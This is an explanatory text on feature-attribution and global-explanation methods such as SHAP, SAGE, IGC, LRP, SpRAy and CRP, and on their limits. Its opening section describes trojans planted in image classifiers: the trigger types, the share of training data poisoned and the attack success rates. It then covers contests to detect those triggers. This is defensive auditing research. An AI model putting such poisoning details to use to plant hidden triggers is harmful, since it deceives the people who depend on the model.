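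### Searching for planted triggers

Casper and colleagues planted 12 *trojans*, four of each of three types, in the image classifier ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden association between a trigger and a wrong label. They created each one by altering or relabelling a small share of the training images, such as one in 3,000.

| Type of trigger | Example | Label it causes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
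| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Object in an ordinary photograph | Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |

They tested 16 attribution methods, including IG, LRP, GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP, under conditions much easier than a real search. The pictures already contained a patch trigger, and each method's only task was to highlight it. They measured the correlation between each method's map and the area of the patch for 100 pictures, using ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG-19. They compared the methods with a simple edge detector, which ignores the network.

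Only *occlusion*, which covers one region at a time and records the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average: the plain gradient, LIME, sampled Shapley values and two methods that remove or shuffle features. IG, LRP, GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP were not among them.

The measure counts the whole patch as the right answer, although a network might recognise the emoji from its mouth alone. It also favours maps with solid regions over grainy ones, much as ROAR does. The poor results therefore don't prove that the scores were wrong, but they suggest that an engineer looking at the maps could easily miss the trigger.

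The claim about untried inputs follows from how attribution works, and the experiment doesn't test it directly. Casper and colleagues tested whether other tools could find the triggers without being given them. These tools use *feature synthesis*, which constructs images or patches that push the network towards a chosen label. The researchers showed the results of nine such tools to 1,000 people and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options. People were right 49% of the time with the best single tool, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but no tool helped them find the style triggers. The survey didn't include attribution maps, so we can't tell from it how much better or worse people would have done with them.

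*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition the following year that improved on these results. One team set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. Entrants also had to guess four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Two of the five entries found all four, but the style triggers were still hard to find.

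One of those two entries, TextCAVs, used gradients, as many attribution methods do. It converts a word into a direction in the network's activations and measures how steeply the score for a class rises in that direction. Words that affect the trojaned network but not a clean one are likely triggers. A user can test "carrot" without a picture of a carrot. Local gradients can therefore help find unknown behaviour if someone supplies the right hypotheses. The automated version also needs a clean network for comparison, which an auditor may not have.

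### Averaging the scores

The most common way to turn local scores into a global summary is to average each feature's absolute SHAP value over many inputs. This average is hard to compute exactly for neural networks, and it can hide how a model works. Suppose two features are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The table compares a model that multiplies them with one that averages them.

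| Input | x₁·x₂ | SHAP scores | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 | ½, ½ |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −½, −½ | 0 | ½, −½ |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −½, −½ | 0 | −½, ½ |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 | −½, −½ |
| Average absolute score | | ½, ½ | | ½, ½ |

The summaries are identical, although the product is pure interaction and the average has none. Knowing x₁ alone helps predict the average but not the product. The individual scores still differ between the models. When x₁ is 1, its score is always ½ in the averaging model, but in the product it is ½ or −½ depending on x₂. A plot of each feature's scores against its values would therefore distinguish the two models.

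#### A score of zero for a feature that matters

Scientists often use average absolute SHAP values to decide which features to discard. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show that this is unsafe with the interventional version of SHAP. They construct a function on ring-shaped data for which a feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point, although the output clearly depends on the feature.

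A smaller example works the same way. Let the model be f = x₁(1 − 4x₂²), and let the data consist of four equally common inputs: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). On all four, the output equals x₁. At (1, 0) the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so SHAP has a difference of 1 to explain:

- If x₁ comes first, SHAP fixes it at 1 and draws x₂ from the data. The output is 1 half the time and −3 the other half, so its average falls from 0 to −1.
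- If x₂ comes first, SHAP fixes it at 0 and draws x₁ from the data, which leaves the average at 0. Adding x₁ then raises the output to 1.

The two changes for x₁, −1 and 1, average to zero. The same happens at (−1, 0), and at the other two inputs nothing changes in either order. So x₁ has a SHAP value of zero on all the data, while x₂ gets a score of 1 at (1, 0). These values result from the model's output of −3, which it gives only for combinations that never occur, such as (1, 1).

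Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a simple correction:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, so that the features become independent.
2. Compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, also using them as the reference inputs.
3. Average the absolute values for each feature.

In the example, shuffling produces rows such as (1, 1), where x₁ has a score of −2. If every combination appears as often as it would by chance, the average absolute score of x₁ rises from 0 to ½, so the user would keep it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's average absolute score after shuffling is small, discarding the feature changes the model's output only slightly. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP scores, even if they are poor estimates of the true Shapley values.

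The converse isn't guaranteed. A feature can have a large average after shuffling because it matters only for impossible combinations, as x₂ does in the earlier model x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂), where x₂ is a copy of x₁. The test can therefore help decide which features to discard, but it doesn't show that all the remaining features are important for real data.

#### Rankings that change with retraining

Averages are also unstable when features are *collinear*, meaning strongly correlated with one another. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

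- *Faithful*: it matches the order of importance in the model.
- *Stable*: it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- *Complete*: it puts every feature above or below every other, with no ties.

To prove this, suppose two features carry nearly the same information, so that some equally good models rely more on the first and others rely more on the second. A complete ranking has to place one above the other. If it is also stable, it keeps that order for every model, so it is wrong for the models that rely more on the lower-ranked feature. The Lean proof checker has verified the argument.

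The paper gives the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. SHAP can rank income as the main factor in about half of 20 retrainings on the same data, and the debt ratio in the other half. How much the two features' scores differ depends on the type of model. In an idealised analysis of boosted trees, the feature that the first tree selects gets an attribution score 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large as the other feature's, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as large. In random forests, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

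The proposed remedy, DASH, averages the SHAP scores of many separately trained models and reports a tie when two features can't be told apart. With at least 25 models, the order of two features changes less than 1% of the time, but features with close scores need more models. The paper's formula requires 68 models when the random variation in the difference between two scores is five times the true difference.

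The theorem limits what we can learn from a ranking about a training procedure or a dataset, but a faithful and complete ranking is still possible for one fixed model. An auditor checking the model a lender uses needs the scores for that model, even if another seed would have produced a different order. Someone who wants to know what predicts default in general should prefer the average and accept the ties.

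### Measuring what improves the predictions

SHAP scores explain outputs whether or not the outputs are right. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, instead measures how much each feature improves a model's predictions over a whole dataset. It uses Shapley values with this value function:

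v(S) = average loss of the mean prediction − average loss using only the features in S

The *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is, for example by the squared error. The SAGE scores add up to the total amount by which the model reduces the loss compared with always predicting the average. Each feature's SAGE score is also the average of its local SHAP scores across examples, when those scores are computed for the loss instead of the model's output.

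Suppose the inputs are again ±1, the model computes x₁ + x₂, and the correct answer is x₁. With no features, the model predicts 0 and the average squared error is 1. With x₁ alone the error is 0, with x₂ alone it averages 2, and with both features it averages 1. The values of the four coalitions are therefore 0, 1, −1 and 0. Adding x₂ lowers the value by 1 in either order, so its SAGE score is −1, while x₁ gets 1. Average absolute SHAP gives both features a score of 1, because the model relies on them equally.

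Covert and colleagues found that SAGE can help identify corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly. Their algorithm saves computation by sampling coalitions and examples together instead of explaining each example fully. It also estimates the uncertainty in its scores, so the user can stop when they are precise enough.

The dispute about absent features applies to SAGE too. Its definition uses the conditional version, but its algorithm fills in absent features independently, as interventional SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey also warn against using global Shapley scores automatically to select features. They cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms don't guarantee a good selection.

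#### Averages of IG and LRP

Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, propose a similar summary based on IG. Their method, IGC, multiplies a feature's IG score by how far the correct answer y is above or below its average, then averages over the dataset:

IGC of feature j = average of [IGⱼ · (y − average of y)] / (σ_f · σ_y)

Here σ_f and σ_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the correct answers. Because IG is complete, the IGC scores add up to the correlation between predictions and correct answers. The table compares the three summaries for the model x₁ + x₂ when the correct answer is x₁.

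| Summary | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SAGE, squared error | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| IGC | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

x₂ is important, harmful or irrelevant depending on the summary, and each result is correct by that summary's definition. None of the summaries reveals hidden interactions. If the models predict perfectly, SAGE and IGC also give each feature half the total for both x₁·x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2.

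Lelièvre and Chen used IGC to study where the brain represents properties of an image. They trained a network to predict the contrast of a picture from the brain activity of people looking at it, and its predictions correlated at 0.56 with the true values. The first visual area, V1, had strongly positive scores, while V2 and V3 had negative ones. Lelièvre and Chen interpret these scores as a sign that the network may have used V2 and V3 to correct overestimates from V1. The method works here because each input always comes from the same place in the brain. They say it doesn't suit photographs in which a cat can appear anywhere.

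Time series also have fixed positions. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to predict the next values of several related series. They averaged the absolute LRP scores of each series at each time lag and treated the series and lags with the largest averages as causes. In simulations, this recovered the true causes about as well as standard methods, or better.

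Their theorem uses squared slopes, which can't cancel as the SHAP changes did in the example above, so an average of zero means that a past value has no direct effect. The theorem requires that causes take time to act, that the model's input goes far enough back and that no hidden factor creates misleading correlations. LRP only approximates the slopes, and the user still has to choose how many causes to keep.

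### Sorting maps into groups

Sometimes one map can expose a flaw that affects a whole dataset. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* gives an example from 2,116 breast-tissue images, each labelled by the cell at its centre. A network trained on them did well on test images labelled the same way, but LRP showed that it concentrated on the centre, and it sometimes missed cancer elsewhere in the image. Averaging the absolute values of the maps over the test set confirmed the pattern, and training on random crops reduced it.

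The same researchers also planted a 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of every cancer image. Each square covered less than 0.1% of the image, and some were hardly visible. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same flaw, so the usual accuracy check did not reveal it, but a single LRP map highlighted the square. In both cases the researchers knew what to look for, which makes the flaw easier to recognise in a map.

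When a flaw affects only some images, someone has to find the right maps among thousands. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, partly automated this search with a method called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis):

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure the similarity between maps and sort them into groups.
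4. Look for groups that are clearly separate from the rest.
5. Have a person inspect those groups and decide what they mean.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier that recognised horses in a well-known set of photographs. SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of riding. In the other two, it relied on a copyright tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision. Adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

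The classifier that relied on the tag was an older type based on Fisher vectors, although researchers often tell this story about neural networks. A neural network trained for the same task used the horse and rider. Individual maps had already revealed the tag before SpRAy found it again.

SpRAy's new finding was that the neural network had learned to use the padding around pictures as a sign of an aeroplane. The software had padded the pictures' borders to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, so it is the better evidence that sorting the maps can reveal what people miss when they look at them one at a time.

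The groups depend on where relevance lies and on what the classifier recognises there. Pictures with the copyright tag formed two groups because the tag was in a different place in upright and wide pictures. The method could also put two different patterns in one group if they occupied the same part of the image.

Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and to images of faces and skin lesions. Their version ranks the classes by how cleanly their maps separate into groups, so a person can start with the most suspicious. They stress that deciding whether a pattern is a flaw often requires expert knowledge. For example, one user might accept the hurdles in the horse pictures as useful context, while another might reject them as a shortcut.

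### From where to what

Achtibat and colleagues developed *concept relevance propagation* (CRP) to show what a network recognised as well as where. It follows the part of LRP's relevance that passes through one *channel*, a filter in a hidden layer:

1. Run LRP from the output back to a hidden layer and rank the channels by relevance.
2. Pick a channel, set the relevance of the others to zero and continue back to the pixels. This gives a map for that channel alone.
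3. Search a dataset for the pictures in which the channel received the most relevance.
4. Show the relevant parts of those pictures to a person, who decides what they have in common.

In the small network used to introduce LRP, x₁ has opposite effects through the two hidden neurons, and these cancel in its total score. Separate maps for each neuron would show both effects.

Step 3 uses relevance because a channel can be highly active without affecting the output. The same channel can also have different example pictures for different classes if the network uses it differently for each.

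An ordinary LRP map of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlighted the head, as such maps did for almost every bird. CRP found channels that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". The dotted texture on the body was the most relevant. The researchers acknowledge that the names rest on their "subjective understanding" of the example pictures. A channel may also respond to several unrelated things, so a name that fits a dozen pictures may not fit the next. Switching the channel off can show whether it affects the decision, but not whether its name is right.

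*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced a later system, SemanticLens, that makes a model's internal parts searchable. According to *X-SYS* (2026), a user can type a word to find parts that respond to that concept, or browse a map of a whole layer. For a single picture, the system ranks the parts with CRP and lets the user change their activity. In one example, writing the word "regular" on a picture of a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, caused a medical model to misclassify it.

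A search helps only if the user thinks of the right word, and the user must also judge whether a model should rely on what the search finds. Global methods generally have this weakness. Anders and colleagues point out that many of them can only measure the effect of concepts chosen in advance.

Schrouff and colleagues accept this limit to get comparable scores for single decisions and the whole model. The user collects examples of a concept, such as red bars, and trains a linear classifier to recognise them from the network's activations. The classifier gives a direction in the hidden layer that represents "red". A version of IG then measures how much of one decision is due to movement in that direction. Averaging these measurements over many pictures gives a global score.

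They tested the method on a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, a task where colour was irrelevant to the correct answer. TCAV, an earlier concept method, found a significant effect of colour in two of the three layers. TCAV counts only whether the slope in the concept's direction is positive or negative, so many tiny slopes can add up to a strong result. The new method correctly found no significant effect of colour, but its scores are not complete and still depend on the choice of baseline.

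### Why people still need local explanations

Defenders of local explanations start from the person affected by a decision. Schrouff and colleagues distinguish between asking why one patient received a diagnosis and asking why a group of patients did. A hospital may need both answers, but knowing that blood pressure matters most on average doesn't tell a patient whether it mattered in their case. Similarly, average importance doesn't tell a rejected loan applicant which factors mattered in their application.

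Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that nonlinear models make this unavoidable, because different features can matter for different inputs. Their example is a network that recognises ships by the sails in one picture, the bow in another and the wheelhouse in a third. Each individual map is more informative than the average of all the maps, which highlights only the centre of the image, where ships usually are.

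A global summary short enough to read has to leave a lot out. A model with 20 yes/no features has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and it may treat each of them differently. One average score per feature can't describe all of that behaviour unless the model is very simple. Adding a score for every pair of features would take 190 more numbers and still miss interactions among three or more. The network's weights describe its behaviour completely, but nobody can read them as an explanation.

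This reply answers the objection that a score holds for only one input, since an applicant needs exactly that, but it doesn't answer the objection about untried inputs. A developer worried about hidden triggers still has to search for them, and can use attribution only after finding a suspicious input.

Even for the applicant, a local explanation can be incomplete, because it covers one decision by one model and can't show that the stated reason depended on chance. In the credit example from *The Attribution Impossibility*, the lender may have to tell a rejected applicant the main reason for the decision. The notice could correctly name income for the model the lender used, while the main reason would have been the debt ratio if the model had been trained on the same data with a different random seed.
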